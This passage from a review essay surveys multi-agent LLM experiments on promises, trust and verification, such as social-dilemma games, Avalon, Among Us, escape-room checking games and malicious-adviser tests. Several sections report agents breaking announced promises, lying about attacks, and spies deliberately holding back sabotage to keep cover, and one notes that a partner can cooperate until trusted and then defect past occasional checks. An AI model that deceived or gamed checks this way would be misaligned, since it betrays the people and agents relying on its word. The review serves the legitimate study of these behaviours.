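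This rate is less alarming than it looks, because a model that ignored its announcement would still contradict it 66.7% of the time on average. The researchers assigned every possible announcement equally often, so such a model would contradict it half the time in the three games with two options and five times in six in the three games with six options. GPT-5-mini's rate was exactly 66.7%. Most of the other models broke fewer promises, and Qwen3-30B broke only 29%, so the announcement probably influenced them somewhat.

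Some broken promises also helped everyone. In the fishing example, the three announced catches add up to 10, and the lake collapses above 9. If the agent keeps its promise to catch 2, nobody earns anything, but if it catches 1, the lake survives and all three get their fish. Agents broke their promises 73% of the time when they could gain by doing so without harming the group, compared with 38% when the gain came at the group's expense.

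Shi and colleagues then had another model, GPT-5.1, read the reasons given for 20,428 broken promises and rate how much awareness of the broken promise each one showed. Overall, 54% of the reasons either never mentioned the announcement or mentioned it without acknowledging the change. The share ranged from 21% for Qwen3-235B to 89% for GPT-5-nano, and was a majority for only four of the nine models. These scores support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that most models broke promises without any stated awareness of doing so.

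The model may have considered its promise even if its reasoning doesn't mention it, because the prompt asked only for brief reasoning. In one published example, Qwen3-30B's reasoning favoured keeping its promise to catch no fish, but its recorded catch was 5.

The two studies put the agents in different positions, so they don't really conflict. An agent that has to compose an announcement will write about it and may plan to contradict it, while one that reads about an announcement it never made can pick the action with the highest payoff. Neither result shows how often agents would break promises they had their own reasons to make.

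### Trust scores after a broken promise

In the ten-round games, trust fell when agents broke their word. The prompt sets a neutral trust score of 3 for agents that have not yet met. In the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, every Claude agent announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, and they then gave one another the lowest possible score, 1.00.

Their scores later rose to 2.92 as the Claude agents became more honest and announced the expensive dish, but they kept ordering it and their average payoff stayed at 2 points. When one GPT agent joined four Claude agents, all five also ordered the expensive dish throughout, yet the Claude agents' average trust in the GPT agent rose from 2.76 in the first five rounds to 4.06 in the last five. The scores therefore measured whether an agent's actions matched its announcements. A high score helps in predicting a partner, but it doesn't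 mean that the partner will cooperate.

In the public goods game, growing honesty was accompanied by cooperation among Claude agents but not among GPT agents. Each agent starts with 5 tokens, and each token contributed to the pool returns 1.5 tokens to the group. GPT agents broke 97% of their announcements in the first round and 5% in the last, while Claude agents went from 100% to 8%. By then the GPT agents were earning 5.03 points, barely more than the 5 they would get if nobody contributed, so they were mostly announcing truthfully that they would contribute nothing. The Claude agents' average payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, so they were contributing about 2 of their 5 tokens.

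It is unclear how much the trust scores contributed to this. Agents saw their scores only while planning in private, not when they announced or chose an action. Shi and colleagues ran no comparison without announcements or scores. The published prompts also contain no statement that another round will follow, so an agent told to maximise its outcome had little stated reason to protect its reputation.

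### Payoff gaps in mixed groups

Shi and colleagues also placed one or two agents of one model among agents of another. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude and GPT agents earned the same when mixed, but Llama agents did badly when mixed with either.

| Group | Speaking order of the lone agent | Lone agent's average payoff | Others' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Llama, four GPT | First | 0.82 | 2.37 |
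| One Llama, four Claude | First | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| One Llama, four Claude | Last | −0.10 | 2.67 |
| One GPT, four Llama | Last | 6.31 | 1.82 |

In the last of these groups, the GPT agent earned nearly the maximum of 6.8. The four Llama agents averaged 1.82, almost exactly what they would earn by ordering the cheap dish in every round. They therefore hardly ever retaliated, although any of them could have earned more by switching. An agent playing grim trigger or tit-for-tat would have retaliated in the second round.

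Shi and colleagues argue that the gaps arise because Llama treats an announcement as a commitment, while GPT and Claude treat it as non-binding and exploit Llama's belief. Several of their own figures don't fit this explanation. Llama agents broke 98% of their announcements when they played only each other. When a lone Llama agent spoke first, the four Claude agents broke only 14% of their announcements, whereas four GPT agents broke 79%. If false promises had caused Llama's losses, it should have lost more to GPT, but it lost more to Claude.

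A simpler explanation is that Llama often orders the cheap dish whatever the others announce. The payoffs imply that the lone Llama agent that spoke first ordered it in about half the rounds with Claude and about a third of the rounds with GPT. If so, the payoff gaps come from what the agents ordered, not from how they understood one another. Running the same groups without announcements would test this directly. Neither explanation accounts for why, when two Llama agents joined three GPT agents, the Llama agents earned more, by 4.38 points to 1.53.

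Shi and colleagues also report the size of the gaps inconsistently. Their conference abstract gives gaps of up to 5 points, but their full results include a gap of 4.49 in the Diner's Dilemma and one of 8.51 in El Farol Bar, where they describe the gaps as below 0.4. The 8.51 comes from a lone Claude agent that went to the bar while four Llama agents stayed at home. The Llama agents earned almost nothing, as they did when they played among themselves, so Claude's gain did not reduce their payoffs. In the Diner's Dilemma, the lone GPT agent lowered each Llama agent's payoff by more than a point per round.

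### Lies about attacks

Agents also lie when they compete for resources. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) built a game in which agents develop industry and armies while sharing a limited natural resource. Agents can declare whom they will attack and then do something else. They lied about their attacks even when the prompt did not give them permission to lie. With permission, they bluffed and misdirected more often, but direct backstabbing did not increase in the same way.

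In some versions, each agent could see how well its neighbours' past declarations had matched their attacks. This record and information about the state of the shared resource reduced depletion. When agents could see their neighbours' status, they attacked more, but more of the resource remained and more agents survived together. Lying and conflict therefore didn't always make the group collapse sooner.

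### Reputation between games

A promise game tests how an agent responds after its partner visibly breaks a promise. Hidden-role games are harder because agents must work out who is lying. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) ran 188 games of The Resistance: Avalon with GPT-5.1 agents, most of which could remember earlier games.

In the five-player version of Avalon, three players are good and two are spies who know each other. One good player, Merlin, also knows who the spies are but must not make this obvious. A leader proposes a team for each mission, everyone discusses the proposal and votes on it, and the chosen players each secretly play a success or fail card. One fail card makes the mission fail. The good side wins after three successful missions, unless one of the spies then correctly guesses who Merlin is. The spies win if three missions fail.

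At the end of every game, the software revealed all the roles. Each agent then wrote a short reflection on its own play and the other players. In the next game, agents received their last three self-assessments and everything they had written about the others.

In the longest series, the same five agents played 50 games. Ellawela counted positive words such as "trustworthy" and "reliable" in the reflections from the first 20 games. Alice and Diana received the most praise, and Bob and Eve the least. Over the remaining games, Alice and Diana joined approved teams 150 times, about 46% more than Bob and Eve, who joined 103 times. Excluding cases in which leaders chose themselves, the difference was still 38%.

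This shows that agents acted on some lasting preference between players, but not that they had learned whom to trust. The software dealt the roles at random in each game, so a player's chance of being a spy was always two in five, whatever its role in earlier games. To be useful, a reputation would have to describe how a player's behaviour as a spy differs from its behaviour when good.

Ellawela reports that agents did form such separate impressions. They called Bob "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he was good and never after games in which he was a spy. But the agents wrote these descriptions after learning the roles, and an agent that has just read that Bob was a spy is unlikely to call him straightforward, whatever he did in the game. A better test would be to have agents describe each player just before the roles are revealed.

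The praise might also result from the team choices rather than cause them. By the third game, Bob already preferred a team of Alice and Diana, citing their straightforward play early on. Players who join more successful missions give others more reason to praise them, which makes leaders pick them again. The names and seating never changed in the series, so a small preference for the first name on a list could have grown in the same way. All of this evidence comes from one series with five players.

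Some agents noticed the problem. In game 35, Bob warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap", because either of the favoured players might be a spy this time, and Eve proposed a new pair.

Memory may have helped the good side. Ellawela ran 60 games with memory and 60 without, in groups of five to ten players. The spies won 40 of the games with memory and 48 of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

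### Spies that wait

A spy on the first mission has a reason not to sabotage it. The first team in a five-player game has only two members, so if the mission fails, a good player on the team knows the other is a spy, and the remaining players know the saboteur was one of the two. A spy that lets the mission succeed keeps its cover and can still win, because the spies can let two missions pass and sabotage the other three.

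Ellawela varied how much GPT-5.1 could reason before each decision. Decisions took 7.5 seconds on average at the lowest setting and 107 seconds at the highest.

| Reasoning effort | Games in which spies let early missions succeed |
|---|---|
| Low | 0 of 6 |
| Medium | 5 of 6 |
| High | 4 of 6 |
| Low, larger comparison set | 27 of 76 (36%) |

At medium and high effort combined, spies waited in 9 of 12 games (75%). The comparison set is a better baseline than the six low-effort games run alongside them, which would make the contrast look even larger. With only 12 games, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 95%, and raising effort above medium didn't increase the rate. The agents also kept their memories between games, so one successful deception could have influenced later games.

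More reasoning therefore probably makes this kind of patience more common, but the experiment can't establish by how much. It also provides little evidence on whether agents would deceive without encouragement, because the spies were prompted to create confusion while appearing trustworthy. Ellawela doesn't report whether the spies that waited won more often.

### What happens to an exposed liar

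A player caught lying can lose its place in the group, lose other players' votes, or retaliate against whoever exposed it. The video game Among Us makes exclusion part of the rules. Most players are crew members who complete tasks, and a few are impostors who kill crew members. When somebody finds a body, the survivors discuss it and can vote to eject a player, whose role then becomes public.

*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) reports on 1,100 text-based games of Among Us played by agents based on Llama 3.2, an older open model. The impostors won more often than the crew. Crews that ejected more players were more likely to win, while the number and length of discussions made almost no difference. The link between ejections and winning follows partly from the rules, because ejecting every impostor is one of the crew's two ways to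 win. Still, the result suggests that a group gains little from discussing its suspicions if it doesn't act on them.

Impostors rarely told outright lies. They mostly gave vague or hedged answers, more so under social pressure, but this seldom improved their chances of winning. They also offered slightly more explanations and denials than crew members. Milkowski and Weninger classify these as factual statements, a category that includes both defending oneself and accusing others, so a rise in it doesn't show whether impostors under suspicion accused their accusers in return.

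The evidence on counter-attacks by exposed agents is very thin, because the rules of these games leave little room for them:

- In Among Us, an ejected player can no longer act, so any counter-accusation has to come before the vote.
- In Avalon, the roles become public only when the game is over. The software assigned the spies their role, so being exposed as one carries no blame. An agent with a grudge could keep its accuser off the next game's teams, but Ellawela did not measure this.
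- In the Diner's Dilemma, an agent can't single anyone out. Ordering the expensive dish costs each of the other diners 1.2 points, whether they lied, accused somebody or did neither.
- In the game by Bhandary and colleagues, an agent can attack a particular neighbour. But a successful attack also takes some of the victim's industry, so an attack on an accuser might only be a way to get richer.

None of these experiments isolates a counter-attack, in which an exposed agent retaliates against its accuser. A direct test could use a scripted player that truthfully accuses the agent of breaking a promise in front of the group. Every agent could then pay a small amount to reduce any other player's earnings, with nothing to gain from doing so. The exposed agent would be counter-attacking if it took more from its accuser than from the other players, and more than it took from the same player when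 that player had stayed silent. Repeating the test with a false accusation would show whether the agent retaliates only when it is exposed or whenever it is accused. Counter-attacks matter most on shared computer systems, where one agent may be the only witness to another's misconduct.

### Coalitions by plan and by habit

Among three or more agents, a coalition can form because its members have agreed to favour one another, or because each separately prefers the same partners. The two kinds can look the same from the outside but respond to different remedies. Blocking private messages, for example, could break up the first kind but would not affect the second.

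Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and then write their orders in secret, is the classic test of planned coalitions. Its rules don't bind players to their promises. In 2022, Meta's system Cicero reached human-level play in Diplomacy by combining a language model with a separate planning system, as Ellawela recounts. Agents in the more recent hidden-role games usually use the same model for both strategy and conversation, without a separate planner.

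The two Avalon spies are also a coalition, assigned by the game. The software tells each spy who their partner is, and the two confer before guessing who Merlin is. Because the alliance is assigned, the game can't show whether agents would form one themselves.

In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), six agents, two each from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, sorted themselves into teams to answer questions that needed mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. In each round, one agent could leave its team to join another or work alone. An episode ended when no agent wanted to move, or after 30 rounds.

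Guo and colleagues call a division into teams Nash-stable if no agent would prefer to switch teams while the others stay put. They checked this by asking each agent three times whether it preferred each of the other teams and taking the majority answer. With a plain question, 41.8% of episodes ended in a stable division. Asking the agents to reason step by step raised this to 58.4%, and a prompt that led them through the members' skills, gaps and coordination costs raised it to 73.2%. Randomly assigned teams were stable 28.3% of the time.

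Teams appear to have been unstable mainly because agents changed their answers. When a question was repeated, agents gave the same answer 64% of the time under the plain prompt and 86% under the most detailed prompt. In one unstable episode, an agent repeatedly joined and left the same team. Guo and colleagues argue that a team of predictable agents can be more stable than one of stronger but erratic agents.

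However, "stable" here means only that the agents had stopped asking to move. Guo and colleagues define a team's value as the average of its best scores in the three skills, minus a coordination cost of 0.15 × *k*^1.3 for *k* members, who share the result equally. The first GPT-4 agent scores 0.68, 0.73 and 0.76, so working alone it gets 0.72 − 0.15 = 0.57. The best scores in each skill among all six agents average 0.76, and a pair has a coordination cost of 0.37, so even an ideal pair would be worth at most 0.39, or about 0.20 to each member.

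The weakest of the six agents would get 0.51 alone. Larger teams do worse than pairs, so by this formula every agent should work alone, and six separate agents are the only Nash-stable outcome. An agent that reported being content in a team was not acting on the payoffs the researchers had defined. The teams may still have been useful, because those that mixed the three models answered 81% of questions correctly, against 68% to 76% for those built from one model. But the experiment measures how consistently agents state their preferences about teams, not whether they can find the alliance that benefits them most.

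It also leaves out much of what makes alliances hard. Guo and colleagues assume that agents report their preferences truthfully, and the agents can't make promises to each other. Nash stability considers only moves by a single agent. Core stability instead requires that no group of agents could all gain by leaving together, as when two allies abandon a third. A division into teams can meet either standard without meeting the other. The models date from 2024, and Guo and colleagues expect newer ones to be more consistent but have not tested this.

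The preference for Alice and Diana in Avalon looks more like a coalition formed by habit than by agreement. No agent in the published extracts proposes a lasting pact, and each leader had its own reasons for choosing them, drawn from similar memories. The five agents were also copies of the same model. Anthropic found that agents with the same weights and similar context tend to make the same choice, so all five could settle on the same favourites without agreeing to do so.

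Researchers could distinguish planned coalitions from coalitions by habit by changing one thing at a time. If the favouritism continues after they remove all discussion between agents, it does not depend on current negotiation. If it disappears when they delete the agents' memories or shuffle the names, it came from the record of past games. If a member keeps favouring its partners after a better offer from outside, researchers can check whether the partners have any way to punish it for leaving. The threat of punishment can hold a planned coalition together, as in a price agreement between sellers, but an agent that leaves a coalition by habit breaks no agreement.

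## Experiments that price trust: when agents check their partners

In the promise games, reporting a trust score cost an agent nothing and didn't commit it to anything. Other researchers make agents pay to check a partner's work. An agent that skips a check risks its payoff on the partner being right, so its choices show how far it relies on that partner. When the experimenters set the prices and risks, they can calculate how much an agent would have gained by checking.

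### When a check is worth its price

An agent should check when the chance that its partner is wrong, multiplied by the loss an error would cause, exceeds the points it gives up to check. Suppose an undetected error loses the agent 10 points, and a check uses up 1 point and always catches the error in time. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 10%.

How quickly a partner's estimated error rate falls below 10% depends partly on what the agent assumes at the start. If it makes the simple assumption that every error rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, then after *s* correct pieces of work and *f* wrong ones, the chance that the next one is wrong is (*f* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2). For a stranger this is 50%. After eight successes in a row it is 10%, and after nine it is 9.1%, so checking is no longer worthwhile.

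One failure raises the number of successes needed from 9 to 18, and a second raises it to 27. An agent that starts with a better opinion of its partner needs fewer successes at first, but each failure still adds nine. So an agent that keeps checking for a dozen good rounds after one mistake may be acting sensibly, and slow recovery of trust is not by itself a sign of a grudge.

This rule considers only the current round. If the agent never learns how unchecked work turned out, a check also provides information for later rounds, and an agent that has stopped checking won't notice a partner that gets worse. In *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) define trust as reduced monitoring and study a strategy that takes this into account. It plays tit-for-tat and gives up some payoff to see every move until the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections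 by a set margin. After that it cooperates and checks only occasionally. If it finds a defection, it returns to tit-for-tat for the rest of the game.

Skipping checks also helps when players sometimes defect by mistake, because an unseen defection cannot start the alternating retaliation that traps two tit-for-tat players. But a partner can cooperate until it has earned trust and then defect. If the agent checks one round in ten, it takes ten rounds on average to catch such a partner.

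*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves that a check has value only if some possible result would change what the agent does. Suppose an agent can act on a partner's report or decline to act, the report has a 20% chance of being false, and a check gives the right answer 90% of the time. A good result lowers the chance that the report is false to 2.7%, and a bad result raises it to 69%. If the loss from acting on a false report is less than 1.4 times the loss from declining, the agent should act even after a bad result. If it is more than 37 times the loss from declining, the agent should decline even after a good one. When a false report could do great harm, the agent may therefore do better to decline without checking.

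### An escape room where checking costs a coin

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured checking in a game where four agents must assemble a four-part password. Each agent knows the answer to one arithmetic puzzle. For the other three, it sees which agents have endorsed an answer, but not the answer itself. Agents start each game with four coins. In every round, an agent can pass, pay one coin to see and solve another agent's puzzle, or volunteer a password.

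A correct password lets all the surviving agents escape with their remaining coins, and dead agents score nothing. A wrong password kills the agent that volunteered it, and if nobody volunteers, one agent dies at random.

Three of the agents are copies of the model Chen is testing. The fourth, D, is a script that gives right or wrong answers on a fixed schedule. Nobody tells the other three when D is wrong, so they have to infer it from a disagreement over D's puzzle or from the death of a volunteer.

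Some models check more than others regardless of what their partners do, so Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games. The table gives the average number of checks per game, counting only games in which D was right. Each run with an error lasted 11 games.

| Model | No memory | Memory, D always right | Memory, D wrong in game 1 | Share of checks aimed at D: no memory → D wrong in game 1 |
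|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 7% → 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 | 3% → 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 24% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 24% → 25% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 | 14% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 | 26% → 22% |

With a reliable D, the first four models cut their checking by roughly 60% to 85%. GPT-5.4-mini cut its checking by less, and Chen's main text and appendix are inconsistent about whether that drop is statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked almost as much as it did without memory.

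Much of the reduction in checking had little to do with D. Without memory, GPT-5.1 aimed only 7% of its checks at D, about 0.2 per game, so nearly all of its decline came from checking copies of itself less. The agents may also have learned a routine for finishing quickly. One Opus agent wrote that earlier games had established a pattern of everyone escaping in one round. The drop shows that a record of success reduces checking, but the agents' responses to errors are better evidence that they track particular partners.

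After D made one error in the first game, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed far more of their checks at D. The two Claude models kept spreading theirs evenly over the team. Opus checked more in total than it did with a reliable D. Sonnet's total was the same in both conditions, although Chen describes its checking as elevated. Chen points out that rechecking everyone penalises the whole team for one member's mistake.

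The Claude models did single out D when the evidence was stronger, aiming more than half of their checks at D after errors in games 1 and 2. Spreading the checks after one error may have been reasonable, because the models couldn't tell from a failed password alone which of its four parts was wrong.

The checking rule gives a rough idea of how fast trust should have recovered. A wrong password costs the volunteer at most four coins and a check costs one, so checking pays while the chance of an error is above 25%. With the same starting assumption as before, an agent should stop checking after three correct answers in a row, or after six if D was wrong in the first game. Chen found that after ten reliable games, most models still hadn't returned to the level of trust they reached with a reliable D. That is slower than the estimate, but the agents had weaker evidence than the rule assumes because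 they saw only indirect signs that D was right.

### Two errors together or far apart

Chen also gave D two errors and varied when they happened. The table shows the published averages for the two Claude models.

| Games in which D was wrong | Opus 4.6: checks per game | Opus 4.6: share aimed at D | Sonnet 4.6: checks per game | Sonnet 4.6: share aimed at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2.23 | 53% | 2.13 | 57% |
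| 4 and 5 | 2.51 | 27% | 2.87 | 39% |
| 1 and 5 | 2.27 | 37% | 2.11 | 24% |

Two errors at the start made the agents much more suspicious of D than errors in games 1 and 5 did, but the total number of checks was almost the same, so clustering the errors mainly affected whom the agents suspected.

Before game 6, both schedules contain two errors and three correct answers. An agent that counted errors but ignored their order would therefore put the chance of another error at 3/7, or 43%, under either schedule.

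The order of a partner's errors can matter to a careful reasoner if the partner's reliability might change. The Dynamic Belief Model, which *Anhedonia and anxiety underlying depressive symptomatology have distinct effects on reward-based decision-making* applies to people's choices, assumes that a hidden success rate can jump to a new random value before any trial. If the chance of a jump is 10% before each game, the chance of an error in game 6 is 35% if D was wrong in games 1 and 2, and 46% if it was wrong in games 1 and 5. Two early errors followed by good answers suggest that the partner has improved. An agent that allowed for change should therefore have forgiven two early errors sooner than two spread-out ones, but the Claude models did the opposite.

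Chen attributes this to the written summary that agents carry from game to game. Two errors in a row lead agents to judge D unreliable, and that judgement stays in the summary, while two scattered errors rarely lead to one. Limited memory may also explain similar habits in people. *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* describes a task in which people's forecasts followed recent events even though the underlying odds never changed, and attributes this to the mental effort of holding precise beliefs. But the agents may also have found it easier to trace two consecutive failures to the same puzzle. Giving them D's full record of right and wrong answers instead of the summary would distinguish between these explanations.

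GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro behaved more as if a partner's reliability could change, in which case recent errors should cause more suspicion than older ones. In games 9 to 11, GPT-5.1 aimed 92% of its checks at D if D's errors had come in games 4 and 5, and 82% if they had come in games 1 and 2. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the figures were 43% and 21%. Opus did the reverse, at 39% and 55%, as if three good opening games still counted in D's favour.

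The averages in the table understate the effect of the errors in games 4 and 5, because three of the nine games averaged came before D's first mistake. This may be why Opus's 27% is lower than its figure for the scattered errors. Chen ran each schedule only ten times per model, so smaller differences between the schedules could be due to chance.

### Why constant checking lost

GPT-5.1 scored highest under all six of Chen's schedules. It averaged 3.80 of a possible 4 coins when D was reliable and 2.60 when D was wrong in the first three games. Gemini 2.5 Flash always scored lowest, with 0.69 to 1.17 coins.

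In games with an unreliable D, Flash made three times as many checks as GPT-5.1 and volunteered a password half as often. Only 44% of Flash's agents survived, compared with 84% of GPT-5.1's, and 99% of Flash's deaths were random eliminations that happened because nobody had volunteered. GPT-5.1 was more willing to risk a wrong password, and about a third of its deaths followed one.

No policy between these extremes was best throughout. With a reliable D, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 3.79 coins, nearly matching GPT-5.1, while Sonnet earned 3.08. After errors in games 1 and 2, Gemini earned only 1.92 coins and Sonnet earned 2.71.

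Chen concludes that requiring agents to check as much as possible would not make them safe. The game supports this only for situations where delay is dangerous, because its rules make delay deadly while a wrong password kills only one agent. Heavy checking would look much better if waiting were harmless and a wrong password killed the whole team. It is also unclear whether Flash failed to act because it was checking or checked because it couldn't decide to act. Limiting the number of checks it can make would test this.

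### Checking when the best choice is known

Chen's game has no calculated best policy, so it can't show exactly how much checking was too much. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, wrote 324 scenarios in which an agent makes three decisions in a row about an imperfect partner. The prompt states how likely the partner is to succeed and what each action costs and reveals. They calculated the best action at every point by working through every possible sequence of actions and results.

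In one scenario, a partner can do three jobs, of types X, Y and X again. The agent can delegate each job for free and see the result, or buy a backup that always succeeds but reveals nothing about the partner. For each type of job, there is a 70% chance that the partner is good at it. The partner succeeds 90% of the time on types it is good at and 30% of the time on the others. After the first job, a software change may alter the partner's ability on X.

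Delegating the first job has an expected cost of 1.12, compared with 1.80 for the backup, and the result helps the agent decide whether to delegate the last job. If the partner succeeds, the chance that it is good at X rises to 87.5%, or 72.5% after allowing for the software change. Delegating the last job then costs 3.18 on average, compared with 3.50 for the backup, so the agent should delegate. If the partner fails, delegating the last job would cost 5.88 on average, so the agent should buy the backup. Learning the first result reduces the expected cost of the last job from 3.50 to 3.27. The result of the Y job provides no information about X, so it should not affect the choice for the last job.

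| Model | All three choices optimal | Needless tests bought (32 scenarios) | Useful tests skipped (42 scenarios) | Paid slightly more now to learn about the partner (15 scenarios) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 0 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 4 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 2 | 1 |
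| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 5 | 3 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was close to optimal. The scores for DeepSeek and Qwen partly reflect formatting problems, because an unreadable reply ended the scenario and counted as an error.

The needless tests come from 74 scenarios in which the agent could pay to test one of two collaborators before work began. Across all models, 61 of the 108 needless tests didn't reduce the expected cost of later decisions at all. The others reduced it by less than the test cost. In one scenario, a test of a junior source cost 0.30 and reduced later expected costs by only 0.046. Every model except Sol bought it, which raised the total expected cost slightly, from 10.01 to 10.26.

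In a route-planning scenario, the option that was cheaper in the first round cost more overall because it revealed less about the advisers. Reserving the routes that two advisers recommended cost 1.837 in the first round, and following one adviser cost 1.860. But reserving both revealed only whether at least one route had worked, while following one showed whether that adviser was right. Over all three rounds, reserving both cost 9.28 and following one adviser cost 8.68. Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 chose to reserve both routes.

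Sonnet 5 was willing to pay for information when the prompt offered it as a separate check. Each of seven scenarios had two versions, one where the agent could learn by dividing the work differently and one where it could buy an audit. Sonnet chose correctly in all seven audit versions and in none of the work-division versions. A count of paid checks, like Chen's, would not show this difference.

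Chu and Huang also tested whether models responded properly to good and bad news about a partner. They wrote 36 pairs of histories with different evidence and, usually, different best choices. Sonnet 5 correctly changed or kept its choice in all 36 pairs, but both of its choices were optimal in only 31. In one pair, the best choice was a basic contract after the partner had passed a quality check and a stricter one after it had failed. Sonnet and Gemini chose the stricter contract after a pass and a guaranteed one after a failure. They adjusted in the right direction but chose more protection than was optimal both times.

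Giving the models the exact probabilities for the partner's hidden state helped only a little. In matched decisions, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones, and Haiku corrected six of its eight but made five new ones. These models had trouble both estimating the partner's reliability and weighing costs and future benefits.

The scenario prompts state the partner's odds, but agents usually have to estimate them from experience. Sol's score therefore doesn't show that it could judge an unfamiliar partner equally well, which GPT-5.4 struggled to do in hide-and-seek. Chu and Huang also ran each scenario only once per model, so their results don't show how much a model's choices vary between runs.

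### One liar, or one agent with the missing fact

An agent also has to decide how much to believe when it can't check. In Anthropic's test, a listener makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, in a world it can't see. It receives reports from four scouts, one of which lies. The reports overlap, so the liar eventually contradicts an honest scout. The prompt doesn't include a warning that a scout might be unreliable.

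Anthropic compared the models with a policy that averages all the reports and with one that ignores the liar once two other scouts have contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the better policy. As the liar lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

In the companion test, four agents discuss two options, such as two job candidates, and then vote. The facts all four know favour the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favour the right one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time.

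Discounting whoever disagrees with the rest helps a listener find the liar, but in the group discussion it leads agents to dismiss a colleague who has the decisive fact. Anthropic therefore argues that making agents more or less sceptical overall would improve one result and worsen the other.

Both situations can set one speaker against three, but the evidence differs. Suppose every source is right 80% of the time, and three independent scouts contradict a fourth. The odds are 16 to 1 in favour of the three. If the three are repeating the same report, it counts only once and the odds are even. Agents in the group discussion often agree because they have all read the same facts. A fact known to only one agent usually doesn't contradict the shared ones, because it concerns something the others couldn't have known.

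Groups may fail mainly because members don't share what only they know, rather than because they disbelieve each other. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested 15 models on 65 problems of this kind. Groups averaged 30.1% accuracy, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. On 18 of the problems, the researchers then added everything each agent knew to its first message. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 groups and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash groups. The agents used the facts once they saw them, so the original groups had failed mainly because members had not shared them.

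Distrust could still be a factor in Anthropic's groups, since Anthropic doesn't report how often the decisive fact came up in discussion. Human groups have similar trouble. A 2012 review by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, cited in *Consilience* (2026), found that groups spent much more time on facts everyone knew than on facts only one member knew. In Li and colleagues' comparison on three problems, human groups were right 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 23.3% for GPT-4.1 groups.

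Li and colleagues also instructed one agent in a group of four to disagree with the others. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% but reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%. When every member was told to be confrontational, GPT-4.1 groups couldn't reach a majority. Doubting the consensus can bring out missing facts, but too much of it can prevent a majority. A narrower instruction worked better. Each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave one reason the leading option might be wrong, and then the group voted. Accuracy rose to 80.0% for GPT-4.1 and 72.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

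### Records that agents ignore and warnings that cost too much

An agent that can't verify a claim can still look at the speaker's record, but models don't necessarily use it. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave small models five past rounds in which one peer had always been right and another always wrong. They trained the models to answer new mathematics and programming questions after reading both peers' replies, then switched the peers so that the reliable one gave the wrong answer. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse, but accuracy changed little when the peers showed their reasoning. For Qwen 2.5-3B, it went from 86.5% to 81.1% on mathematics and from 86.5% to 89.2% on programming. The models were judging the replies rather than relying on the record, which can work well if they can spot a bad argument. But this left them vulnerable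 when both peers were wrong, and accuracy fell to 48.7% on mathematics and 32.4% on programming.

Zhou and colleagues also had untrained models read only the record and write a profile of each peer before seeing the new question. This usually improved the models' answers, in one case from 50.0% to 75.7%.

General warnings have a downside that depends on how common dishonest partners are. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six current models on three tasks: finding a safe download among malicious websites, choosing between marketplace listings that included a scam, and choosing a code change that fixed a security flaw. Without advice from another model, they succeeded about 71% of the time. Honest advice raised this to 91%, and malicious advice reduced it to about 31%.

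The models could tell good advice from bad. When Robinson and colleagues asked them to rate the suggested action from −1 to 1, they rated honest suggestions 0.54 on average and malicious ones −0.47. They often followed the bad advice anyway, much as models in earlier experiments failed to act on accurate estimates of an opponent.

Robinson and colleagues then added to the prompt a warning that the advice might be manipulative. Success rose by 18 points when the adviser was malicious and fell by 16 when it was honest. At those rates, if every success counts equally, the warning helps overall only when more than about 46% of advisers are malicious.

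They also built a system in which the model chooses its own action without seeing the advice. Separate calls to the model identify and rate the adviser's recommended action. If the two actions differ, the software compares trust in the adviser with the model's estimated success rate and follows whichever is higher. With a malicious adviser, this recovered 36 of the 41 points lost. With an honest adviser, it lost 17 of the 20 points gained, so the result was close to ignoring advice.

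This follows from the trust formula, which starts trust at 0.5 and raises it to 0.5 + 0.25*v*² after one round with a positive rating *v*. In the marketplace and code tasks, the agent makes only one decision, so a model with a 70% success rate would follow the adviser only if it rated the suggestion above 0.89, but honest suggestions averaged 0.54. Over a longer series of decisions, trust could build up until the model followed good advice.

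## Simulated markets: price agreements and their breakdown

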